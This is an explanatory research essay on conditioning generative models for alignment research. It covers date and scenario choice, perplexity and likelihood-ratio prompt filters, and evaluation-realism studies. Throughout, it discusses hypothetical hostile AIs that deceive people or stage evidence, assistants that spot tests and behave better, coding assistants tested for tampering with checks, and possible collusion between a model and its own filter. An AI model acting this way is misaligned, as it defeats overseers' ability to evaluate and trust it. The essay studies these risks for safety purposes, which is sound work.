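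Asking for a full solution to alignment in the present can be more suspicious than asking for one in the future. A solution may be reasonably likely by 2050, but it is extremely unlikely this week, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might attribute its sudden appearance to a hostile AI that has already deceived everyone. Suppose the model assigns a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a hostile AI existing now and 5% to one existing by 2050. Suppose also that, if there is no hostile AI, it assigns a probability of $10^{-7}$ to people publishing the solution this week and 10% to their having published it by 2050. If a hostile AI would certainly stage the solution, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 91% that the AI wrote it in the present case and 34% in the 2050 case. The future is safer in this example even though it is far more likely to contain a hostile AI, but neither probability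 is acceptable. The present is safer for a request that people could easily meet today, because the prior odds of a hostile AI are about one to a million now and one to 19 in 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about which is better. They suggest that developers could make an imagined present less surprising by removing training data that contradicts it. This works only if the model doesn't learn to predict the filter instead of the world.

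Jermyn proposes the mildest use of the future in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, which is to ask for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, as it will look in five years. This needs no unusual condition, and the user can shorten the period if five years seems too risky. The user can also add to the prompt that researchers spent more time on the most important problems, or ask what they later wished they had done instead. Separate runs can explore different research topics, as long as the predicted researchers don't consult predictions of themselves.

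The risk grows with the length of the period because somebody may build a hostile AI within it. Lucassen thought ten years might be fine and a thousand almost certainly would not be. Jermyn's five years, counted from his post, end in 2027, and AI can already do a good deal of technical writing. A model that accurately predicted the Forum of 2031 might well predict many posts written or drafted by AI, so it is no longer clear that a short forecast stays within human precedent, as it seemed to in 2022.

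### Whether models predict the future at all

Training doesn't determine whether a prompt with a future date, such as a textbook from 2050, leads to a real forecast or to a text that somebody wrote today and dated ahead. Hubinger and colleagues examined this in early 2023 and guessed that the models of the time mostly produced text from an alternative version of the present. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told to write from a future date.

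Hubinger and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text revealed the year. But its judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when the date was in a year without midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. They "weakly" concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an example from their paper in which a future date had seemed to improve an answer about alignment, because further tests left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

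These were informal trials on a model that is now several generations old. Desai and colleagues' experiment with altered years suggests that newer models may rely much less on a typed date. But the experiment changed the date to 2026, the year of the study, so it doesn't show how these models treat a text dated 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model to make real forecasts by presenting the training data in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. However, if each step forward in time covers only a few minutes or days, the model may not learn to predict decades ahead, and if the steps are long, there will be few of them to learn from.

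### Dates and web addresses

A date in the body of a text is weak evidence of when it was written because anyone can type it. Hubinger and colleagues propose attaching the true date and web address to every training document as metadata. A user could then ask for a post on a particular site in a particular year by filling in these fields. This should make the model less likely to write a parody, since most parodies of a research forum appear on other sites.

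They would place the metadata at random points in each document and vary the order of date and address. The user could then interrupt a text anywhere, insert the marker that opens a metadata block, and see which dates and sites the model predicts. This would help check whether a prompt has precedent. If prompt A looks like a researcher's notes from this week, the model should predict a recent date and a plausible site, not 2019 or a collection of prompts. A field for human or AI authorship would be even more informative, but developers would first have to know who wrote each document.

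Metadata is still only an observation that could be false, and a model that has seen wrong labels will allow for more of them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine metadata in training. False metadata in a prompt should do no harm if it never enters the training data, provided the model has learned to predict that data and not every stream of text that resembles it. Keeping it out may be hard, because users post their prompts online and the next round of data collection can pick them up, so developers would need to remove them.

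### Making AI less likely

A user can condition on events that slow AI down instead of moving the date. Hubinger and colleagues list a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, damaged supply chains, a sharp rise in the price of computing power, a collapse of investment in AI and a catastrophic solar flare. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to keep working for a long time. Such events can be useful even if nobody wants them, as long as they are likely enough under the model and bad enough for AI development.

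Jermyn's example in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* is much milder. In it, the United States bans the export of designs for machine learning chips, and manufacturing falls behind by a few years while American companies build new factories. The country's long record of protectionist policies gives this scenario better precedent than a world war and should make it plausible to a model.

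Jermyn also considers larger changes, such as the rise of a religion that sees dignity only in human work and turns society away from AI. He thinks the order of the conditions matters here, because if the prompt begins with many convenient changes in human values, the best explanation may be a hostile AI manipulating everyone. He therefore suggests starting with something mild that makes advanced AI very unlikely during the period, then introducing the social changes gradually, perhaps a month at a time. An ideal reasoner that received all the conditions together would reach the same conclusion whatever their order, so the benefit must come from choosing each later condition to be likely given the earlier ones.

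In the comments on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn suggested choosing the condition at random so that a hostile AI could not foresee it. For example, any of a thousand weather patterns might push politics in a useful direction. Lucassen replied with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each equally helpful and each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, an AI that stages one of the four will match the choice a quarter of the time, so the observation doubles the odds of a hostile AI. But "one of these four events happens" has a natural probability of 1/2, and conditioning on it also doubles the odds. The random choice gains nothing over a vaguer condition. It is better to write that chip production fell sharply than to specify which earthquake hit which factory.

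The safety of these prompts still depends on the model's own prior, and a model with enough information about international politics might assign nuclear war a probability near zero. For future events, the user can ask the model for its probabilities beforehand, though Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for an imagined present. As a fallback, they suggest adding that experts agree on some relatively safe way to build AI, so that any AI the model does predict is more likely to be friendly. This addition also makes the scenario somewhat less probable, and it requires the user to know of a method that deserves the experts' trust.

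### The past

Before capable AI existed, people wrote almost all text. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to use this. Developers can train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about the years between that date and the present. Or they can train it on text from all dates and ask it about a past that went differently.

With an early cutoff, the relevant prior is the probability that a hostile AI existed at the cutoff, which should be much lower than the probability that one exists today. The user can also invent events after the cutoff without contradicting the model's training text. The drawbacks are that there is less text to train on and only a short period to ask about. Jermyn thought a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little data for a useful model. A 2021 cutoff would be far less of a limitation, since GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on text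 of about that age. But it would still exclude research needed to understand many of today's problems, so the user would have to supply that research in the prompt.

Hindsight can make prompts set in the past more useful. Lucassen imagines researchers who train a model on data that ends five years earlier. They then condition the model on their past selves having chosen a research plan that now looks clearly better than the one they followed. This works best if the original choice depended on small accidents, because the alternative is then not very improbable. The prompt describes real people doing something they nearly did, so it stays close to human precedent.

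A model trained on recent data has already learned what happened in the past. If a prompt includes a nuclear war in 2020, the model might treat the text as fiction or as a record somebody has tampered with, or it might revert to the events in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is much more promising if the model generalises well, because the user could then describe long histories without AI, much as patient research did, but they don't claim to know that it would.

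Even with an early cutoff, the model's own existence is a clue about later events. A model that can estimate its size, or how much text it was trained on, may infer that people went on to build powerful predictors and end every history it generates that way. It could even place its own construction too early, since it has no information about how long that took. A request for a researcher's notes from 2022 is fairly safe from this problem, unlike a request for the following century of research.

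### Training data without AI text

Developers could also keep recent text and remove whatever AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn from human writing that AIs exist, but also learn that its data never contains their output. It would then continue any text as a person would, including texts about AI. Lucassen also considers a different filter, which removes the material that makes a hostile AI seem likely. That filter makes the model less capable, and a model that has read nothing about dangerous AI would be of little help with alignment.

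The filter has to be extremely good, because even one AI document that gets through breaks the rule that none do. Suppose AI wrote 20% of a billion documents, and a filter removes 95% of the AI documents and 2% of the human ones. Ten million AI documents would remain, about 1.3% of what is left. These are likely to be the ones that look most human, so the model might learn that AI writing gets through the filter when it looks human enough.

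Even strong models made some mistakes in Desai and colleagues' test, and developers would also have to decide what counts as AI text. A filter based on prose keeps an article if a person wrote every word of it around an AI's argument, but discards a text that an AI polished even if the ideas are entirely human.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of this problem potentially fatal. A hostile AI could influence the model by persuading people to write particular text, which would pass even a perfect filter. They also note that nobody understands how models generalise from the way their data was collected, so a model trained on clean data may still predict an AI author when the prompt suggests one. Clean data makes the model less likely to predict an ordinary AI author for an ordinary prompt, which is valuable now that such authors are common. It helps much less with prompt B, because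 no person could have written that text.

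## Testing a prompt by its probability under the model

A rule about dates or settings leaves a person to judge whether a prompt is plausible enough. An imitator assigns a probability to every string of text, so developers could instead have software refuse any prompt whose probability is too low. Researchers have suggested similar filters for image classifiers and other models since at least 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea as fitting a second model to the training inputs and making no prediction for any input to which that second model assigns a low density.

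### Surprise, perplexity and thresholds

For a prompt $x$ made of tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the log-probability is

$$\log_2 p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

and the average surprise per token, in bits, is

$$s(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x).$$

Perplexity is $2^{s(x)}$. A surprise of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, so the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

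To build the filter, a developer computes the surprise of many genuine documents that the model has not trained on, and picks a threshold. A common choice, according to *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), is the value that lets through 95% of genuine examples, which means refusing one genuine prompt in twenty. The software then scores each new prompt, passes it to the model if its surprise is below the threshold, and otherwise refuses it. The genuine documents should be of the same kind as the prompts, because laboratory notes full of abbreviations may exceed a threshold set on news articles.

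Perplexity measures a kind of familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds a high correlation between the perplexity of statements under OLMo, an open model, and how often their word sequences occur in OLMo's training corpus, Dolma. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that familiar wording often helps performance too. They tested roughly 100 to 180 versions of the prompt for each of several tasks on models including OPT and Bloom. When the largest OPT model sorted news stories by topic, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy was −0.77. Choosing prompts for low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. There were exceptions, such as film reviews, where the same OPT model gave more probability to the right answer when the prompt had a higher perplexity.

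These results suggest that a perplexity filter would sometimes improve the output. But Gonen and colleagues compared different wordings of the same request, whereas a safety filter has to detect unprecedented situations described in familiar language.

### The wording and the event

Refusing every prompt whose probability $p(x)$ is below the model's prior for a hostile AI would rule out almost all text, even though this threshold seems to follow naturally from the floor argument. An ordinary text of 500 tokens at 3 bits each has a probability of $2^{-1500}$, or about $10^{-452}$. With a prior of $10^{-6}$, or about 20 bits, the filter would reject any ordinary text longer than six tokens. Dividing the number of bits by the text's length solves this problem, but the result can no longer be compared with the floor, because a surprise of 3 bits per token doesn't correspond to any particular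 probability of an event.

The number $p(x)$ is the probability of one exact wording, whereas the floor concerns the event that the wording reports. People could report the same event in an enormous number of ways, and its probability is spread over all of them. Suppose that $x$ is a true report of an event $E$, and let $H$ again be the hypothesis that there is no hostile AI. Then

$$-\log_2 P(x\mid H)=-\log_2 P(E\mid H)-\log_2 P(x\mid E,H).$$

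The first term on the right is the surprise of the event and the second is the surprise of the wording. For prompt A, the researcher's notes, the first term is close to zero and the wording accounts for nearly all of the 1,500 bits. For prompt B, the full solution to alignment, suppose the event has a probability of $10^{-8}$, or about 27 bits. If the wording again contributes 1,500 bits, the event raises the average surprise from 3.00 to 3.05 bits per token and the perplexity from 8.0 to 8.3. Genuine documents surely differ from one another by much more than this. A few unusual names could add 27 bits, and a user could remove 27 bits by replacing some rare phrases with common ones. In a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the event would add only about 0.005 bits per token.

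Even those 27 bits may never appear in the score, because the model scores a text, and people often write about things that haven't happened. A document that claims to solve alignment is only as surprising as somebody making the claim, which people do fairly often. Prompt B can be fluent, well organised and low in perplexity because it is the kind of text that overconfident authors and novelists write. The filter would pass it, and the model would continue as one of those authors. If the user adds evidence that the text has a different kind of author, such as endorsements or news reports, the longer prompt can also have a low average surprise, since these are easy to write in a conventional style.

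Averaging makes this worse, but looking at individual tokens only partly fixes it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a few words and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. A developer could do the same with prompt B by replacing "full solution" with "partial solution" and comparing the log-probabilities. The effect of the shared wording would mostly cancel out, leaving a measure of how much more surprising it is for somebody to claim a full solution than a partial one. This still doesn't measure how likely a full solution is to exist.

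*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models give less probability to sentences about impossible events than to those about unlikely ones. It tested 35 base models on 154 pairs of English sentences and 57 pairs in Mandarin. In one pair, the unlikely sentence had an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the impossible one had a brake doing so. "Brake", unlike "explorer", is related to cars. In this hardest comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. The models did much better when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure.

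The experiment shows that the right vocabulary can outweigh the plausibility of what a sentence describes. Prompt B has plenty of that vocabulary, since anyone who writes it will mention theorems, training methods and reviewers. But the experiment used short sentences and crude impossibilities, so it doesn't show how a model would score a long technical document.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look probable

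A low score can also be misleading when nobody has optimized the input to get one. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The model rated the house numbers as more probable than new CIFAR-10 images, contrary to what the researchers expected. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.464. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model behaved similarly. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable than house numbers.

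Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that basic probability explains this result. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data.) If a model has correctly learned a bell curve centred on zero, points from a much narrower bell curve with the same centre will score better on average than the training data, because they all lie where the density is highest. Roughly the same is true of house numbers and CIFAR-10, because the house numbers have a similar average and less variation.

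Unusual text can also be highly probable under a model. A page that repeats one sentence soon becomes very predictable, although few people write such pages. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a real sequence usually has about ten tails. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of genuine data. This test detects the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the earlier study. A prompt filter of this kind would reject prompts that score too high as well as those that score too low. It would catch a page of repetition, but there is no reason to expect prompt B's score to fall outside the normal range.

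Perplexity has also done poorly as a warning sign in language models. Hofmann and colleagues took a model trained to summarise BBC news and gave it texts from four other sources. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random familiar example as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The perplexity of the summaries averaged 64%. The threshold that let through 95% of familiar cases also let through 63% of unfamiliar ones. AUROC was highest on Reddit posts, at 83%, and worse than guessing on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, at 42%. This is a bad pattern for a safety filter, which most needs a reliable signal on prompts that closely resemble genuine documents.

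Hofmann and colleagues' own method examines the model's internal representation of each token without first averaging them all, and it raised the AUROC to 96%. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also tests internal representations, using mean perplexity alongside the distance between a conversation's representation and those of familiar conversations. Such methods may be much better at recognising an unusual kind of text, but they still measure how unfamiliar an input is. A well-made version of prompt B may be an entirely familiar kind of text about an event that has never happened.

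### Comparing explanations

Zhang and Wischik argue that the right test compares two explanations of the input instead of asking how probable it is under one. If $H$ and $M$ are the human and hostile-AI hypotheses, then

$$\frac{P(M\mid x)}{P(H\mid x)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid M)}{P(x\mid H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. No test of the same input misses fewer cases of $M$ at a given rate of false alarms than a threshold on this ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). The ratio also removes the problem of length, because the improbable wording of prompt A cancels out. If people and a hostile AI would also word prompt B alike, the ratio reduces to $P(E\mid M)/P(E\mid H)$, the quantity in the floor argument.

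A threshold on plain probability is a likelihood-ratio test with a very poor alternative. Zhang and Wischik show that it compares the training distribution with one that treats every input as equally likely, which for text means someone typing tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random typing averages about 15.6 bits per token, so any fluent prompt at 3 bits per token passes easily. Perplexity filters are therefore good for catching garbled text but provide very little evidence about which intelligent author wrote a fluent prompt.

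Better alternatives can help a great deal. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested whether it could recognise fragments from classes discovered later. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, largely because it depended on how many of the letters were G or C, a general property that says little about the class. They then trained a background model on the same fragments with some letters changed at random. This preserved the general statistics but destroyed the finer patterns. Scoring each fragment by

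$$\log\frac{p_{\text{main}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

raised the AUROC to 0.755. On the problem of CIFAR-10 and house numbers, a ratio of this kind raised it from 0.095 to 0.931. Bacteria that were genetically closer to the training classes remained harder to detect.

*Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio separates the two groups better on average only if the background model gives the unfamiliar data a higher log-likelihood than the familiar data. Otherwise the ratio leaves the separation unchanged or makes it worse.

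*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain in detecting AI writing. Detectors that treat predictable text as a sign of AI tend to flag formal human prose, which is also predictable. In one test, a score based on predictability rated formal human writing as more AI-like than informal human writing 78% of the time. Adjusting the score for how probable human text would normally be reduced this to 51%, about chance. Without this correction, a filter that rejected prompts with unusually low perplexity could refuse the careful, formal documents a researcher might want to use.

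To apply this to prompts, a developer could train one model on human documents and another on ordinary AI documents of the same kind, then subtract their log-probabilities. This should help with the bland AI authors that are now common, because there are plenty of examples to train on. But small per-token errors add up. If the difference is wrong by 0.05 bits per token, the total error over 500 tokens is 25 bits, almost as much as the surprise of the event in prompt B.

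Nobody can train a model on documents by a hostile AI capable of staging what people observe, because none are known to exist. A developer could instead have one model score the prompt twice, first under a heading that attributes it to a human researcher and then under one that attributes it to a deceptive AI. The model would only score text, so nobody would have to read anything written in the character of that AI. But the result would reflect the training data about how such an AI writes, much of which is fiction. A competent deceiver would write like a human researcher, so the wording would be equally probable under both headings and the comparison would depend entirely on the probability of the event.

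### Asking for the probability of the event

If a score for the text can't isolate the event, the user can try to get the event's probability from the model directly. Bayes' rule gives a useful target. Since $P(E\mid M)$ is at most 1,

$$P(M\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(M)}{P(E)}.$$

If the event is at least 100 times as probable as the existence of a hostile AI, the chance that one exists given the event is at most 1%, however good it is at staging observations. The factor of 100 matters because $P(E)$ includes cases in which the AI stages the event. Suppose again that $P(M)=10^{-6}$ and $P(E\mid H)=10^{-8}$, and that the AI would certainly stage the event. Then $P(E)$ is slightly above $10^{-6}$, so a filter with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ would let the prompt through, even though a hostile AI accounts for 99% of that probability.

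To estimate $P(E)$, the user can start from an ordinary present-day prompt, sample many continuations up to the relevant date and count how many include the event. With $P(M)=10^{-6}$, the target is $10^{-4}$, and 100,000 samples should contain about ten examples of an event that just meets it. If there are none, the true rate is probably below $3\times10^{-5}$ and the user should choose a milder event. This method is practical for short texts, but some kinds of text give misleading estimates. Newspapers report disasters far more often than uneventful days, so the share of generated articles that mention a catastrophe would greatly exaggerate its probability. A better choice is a text that would mention the event if and only if it happened, such as an official yearly table of chip production.

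Asking the model to state a probability in words takes less computation but is less reliable. An imitator that completes the sentence "The probability of a chip export ban by 2028 is" predicts what some author would write there, which may differ from the probability implied by its own samples. People also estimate very small probabilities poorly. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that participants could distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, but gave both essentially the same likelihood ratings, close to zero. A model that learned from human estimates may similarly use "almost impossible" for both $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$, and the filter depends on the difference. It is hard to check such small probabilities against forecasting records, because an event with a probability of $10^{-4}$ should come true only once in 10,000 questions.

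The user can also divide the event into steps, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates. Each number is then large enough to check against experience. But the errors multiply too. If a model's estimates for five steps are each double the true probability, the product is 32 times too high.

Direct questions are harder to use for an imagined present, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, probably because the model's training data already shows that the event didn't happen. If the prompt says that every laboratory agreed last month to cooperate on alignment, the model's actual estimate of the probability is close to zero. The user wants to know how probable the agreement was before the outcome was known, but that depends on how much recent information the estimate should leave out. The answer might be 1% given what was known two years ago and one in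 a million given what was known last week. A model whose training data ends two years ago avoids the problem, because its data stops before the supposed date of the agreement.

Ranking events by probability is easier than estimating their exact probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from more to less likely, measuring how the model's work improves further down the list, and stopping when it no longer improves. This avoids improbable prompts that bring no benefit, but the user still can't tell whether the last useful condition was already below the probability floor.

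### Which model should do the scoring

The base model is the natural choice for scoring the text, because its training objective was to match the probabilities of documents. Later training changes those probabilities for other reasons. If reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the base model reached its ideal result, the new distribution would be

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

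where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A text that raters like therefore looks more probable than it is. With $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward adds about 14 bits, half of the surprise of the event in prompt B. In practice, developers mostly train assistants on their replies and not on the users' messages, so the effect on the probability of a prompt may be less regular than this formula suggests.

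The choice of model is less clear for questions in words. A further-trained model is more likely to answer the question, while a base model may continue with another question or a story. Laubrock's results show that neither model reliably updates correctly. Sampling from the base model and counting the results avoids relying on such answers, but takes much more computation.

The floor depends on the prior of the model that writes the output, whichever model does the scoring. A small scorer can catch garbled prompts, but it may assign a fairly high probability to an event that a larger model has enough information to rule out. If the output comes from a further-trained assistant, the base model's score covers only part of the condition. Where further training acts as additional conditioning, as Hubinger and colleagues think it sometimes may, the assistant predicts what would follow from the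 prompt together with everything the training implied, and that combination can be much less realistic than the prompt alone. The developer can avoid this mismatch by having the base model write the output too, but users of a commercial assistant usually can't, because they have no access to the base model or its probabilities.

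## Testing a prompt against records of real human situations

Before accepting a prompt, developers could search records for real cases of the situation it describes, since the text's probability doesn't show whether anyone has been in that situation. They would first have to decide when two situations count as the same.

### When two situations are the same

Since almost no prompt has an exact match, a usable rule must list the features that two situations have to share to count as a match, such as the writer's role, the task, the information available, the time, the stakes and the audience. Choosing these features is a case of the reference-class problem, an old problem in statistics and philosophy. For example, an insurer could estimate a 50-year-old cyclist's risk of dying this year from the records of 50-year-olds, of cyclists or of people with her blood pressure. She belongs to all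 three groups, but the estimate differs for each.

A narrow rule might require a match on all six features. It would probably refuse prompt A, the researcher's notes on a bounded problem, if the notes mentioned a result published last week, because nobody else has recorded working on that problem with that information. This would be a mistake, since many notebooks show how researchers handle such problems. The rule would correctly refuse prompt B, the full solution to alignment, once the user added endorsements from leading researchers. But it would accept the opening of a letter copied from a real fraudster, because the original letter is an exact precedent.

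A broad rule might require only that the prompt describe a specialist writing up work on a hard problem for colleagues. It would rightly accept prompt A, but it would also accept prompt B with all its endorsements, because mathematicians have solved famous problems and their colleagues have confirmed the proofs. The rule leaves out the most important fact, that nobody has solved this particular problem. A good rule therefore has to cover both the starting situation and any outcome the prompt implies.

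Comparing a prompt with records on more features makes a match more informative but harder to find. If each of six features had ten possible values, there would be a million kinds of situation. Twelve features would give a trillion, most with no records. The features worth keeping are those that change what people do, which developers can sometimes test. If researchers' notes look much the same on Mondays and Fridays, the matching rule can ignore the day of the week. But no record shows how people behave when the stakes are higher than anyone has ever faced, so under a cautious rule, a prompt with such stakes would not match records with lower ones.

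### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for documents that match the prompt. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that could do part of this, though they built it to trace a model's output, not to check prompts. It searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model. The tool uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can find any phrase quickly.

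For each position in a text, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those with the longest and rarest wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search took 4.5 seconds on average for outputs that averaged 458 tokens.

These matches are word for word and can't extend past the end of a sentence, because the tool excludes any run with a full stop or line break in the middle. But the facts that define a situation, such as who is writing and what depends on the result, are usually spread over many sentences. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a model's story matches fan fiction about hobbits. A real traveller's diary could contain the same phrase, but the fan fiction would not be a precedent for the traveller's situation. Similarly, if a user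 assembled prompt B from phrases that all occur in real papers, the search would return many matches.

The search can also miss a situation that does have precedent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables, which doesn't change what the code does. Every new name interrupted a match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. The same problem would arise with a prompt that changes the names and places in a real laboratory notebook.

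Even a relevant match may share only the prompt's topic. When a human expert rated the relevance of documents retrieved by an early version of OLMoTrace on a scale from 0 to 3, the top document for each output averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as evidence for what the model wrote or as the cause of it.

A better search would compare situations instead of words. Developers could have a model describe every training document by features such as role, task and stakes, and then search the descriptions. This should find the notebook with changed names. But "a researcher announces a full solution to alignment" would describe a crank's blog post, a chapter of a novel and a real breakthrough equally well, so someone would still have to check whether the event happened. The search would also treat many ordinary situations as unprecedented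 because the people in them never published anything.

### Asking a model whether the prompt is genuine

Hubinger and colleagues consider filtering inputs with a discriminator, a model trained to tell genuine documents from constructed prompts, and passing only the inputs it classifies as genuine. This works only if the discriminator is accurate and at least as good at recognising constructed prompts as the main model. Otherwise, the main model may identify a prompt as artificial after the discriminator has accepted it. A fast filter has another limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt for some language models.

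Hubinger and colleagues object that some things are easier to check than to fake, which is also true of the signed endorsements they suggest for ruling out parody. Anyone with a researcher's public key can verify a signature, but nobody can forge one without the private key. So a user who invents an endorsement for prompt B can't give it a valid signature, and a sufficiently capable model could detect that it lacks one.

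Ordinary details cause a milder version of the same problem. Someone constructing a document has to make all the dates, measurements and references agree, while a checker needs to find only one mistake. If a prompt contains 50 such details and each has an independent 98% chance of passing, the whole prompt passes only 36% of the time. Some details, such as a note that the writer slept badly, are easier to invent than to check. Prompt A can consist mostly of such details, whereas prompt B needs theorems, reviews and news reports, which give a discriminator far more to check.

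The user can leave out details that are hard to fake and let the model fill them in with its own expectations. Hubinger and colleagues see two difficulties with this. It is hard to be sure that every such detail has been removed, and the omissions could themselves suggest that the document is a prompt, because the missing details are exactly the ones a user couldn't fake.

They also suggest a different use for a discriminator, which is to condition on its output without supplying a document. For example, the user could condition on a discriminator classifying an image as containing a dog, without providing the image. The user then can't introduce inconsistencies by accident. For text, the condition could be that a discriminator has classified a set of research notes as genuine. But this is still an observation conditional, and fake notes that the discriminator misclassifies as genuine would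 satisfy it too.

### Evidence from tests of AI systems

Researchers who test AI assistants face much the same problem as someone constructing a prompt. They try to invent situations that a capable model will take for real, because an assistant that recognises a test may behave better than it does in normal use. Many use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the target model uses, while the target model responds.

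Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, show a judge model one test transcript and one transcript of real use. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test as the more realistic, and a rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. In tests of whether a coding assistant would tamper with a program's checks instead of fixing the program, Petri's ordinary transcripts won 4.6% of comparisons. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give an assistant), tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%, though the judge still picked the real transcript about two-thirds of the time.

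Later results support Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the discriminator match the main model. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had one auditor test three Claude models, and each model then judged transcripts of its own tests. The tests won 66% of comparisons when the small model Haiku 4.5 was the judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. The transcripts differed because each model wrote its own replies, but the gap is large enough that a filter based on Haiku would probably pass many prompts that Opus could identify as constructed.

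Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried to improve the tests by having a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it, then choose the most realistic version. In their main experiment, this raised the win rate from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. A prompt filter could similarly use the main model as its own discriminator, which would guarantee that the discriminator and the model were equally skilled. But the model would then have some control over which prompts it received. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates an opportunity for collusion, though they saw no sign of it.

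Making the tests more realistic also moved them away from their purpose. With GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This kind of editing would probably damage Prompt B badly, because the easiest way to make a full solution to alignment more realistic is to turn it into a partial solution, which is no longer what the user wanted.

### Strange situations and artificial documents

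A discriminator may reject a prompt because the document looks artificial or because the situation is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised tasks from records of how the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a coding assistant, then had Petri recreate the tasks in an imitation of the assistant's software. When shown a real transcript and a recreated one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the recreation, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the situation was so sensitive and the stakes so high.

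This is encouraging for prompt A, since a constructed document about an ordinary task can be hard to distinguish from a real one. Careful writing helps prompt B less, because the event it describes is still extraordinary. Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a test where the model learned that it was about to be shut down and replaced. Adding real system prompts and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

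Success on ordinary tasks may not last as models improve. Ahlqvist and colleagues started tests with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each resulting transcript with the original. Neither of their methods alone reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, even though both transcripts had the same task. The two studies used different software and recreated the tasks in different ways, so newer models may only partly explain the difference in results.

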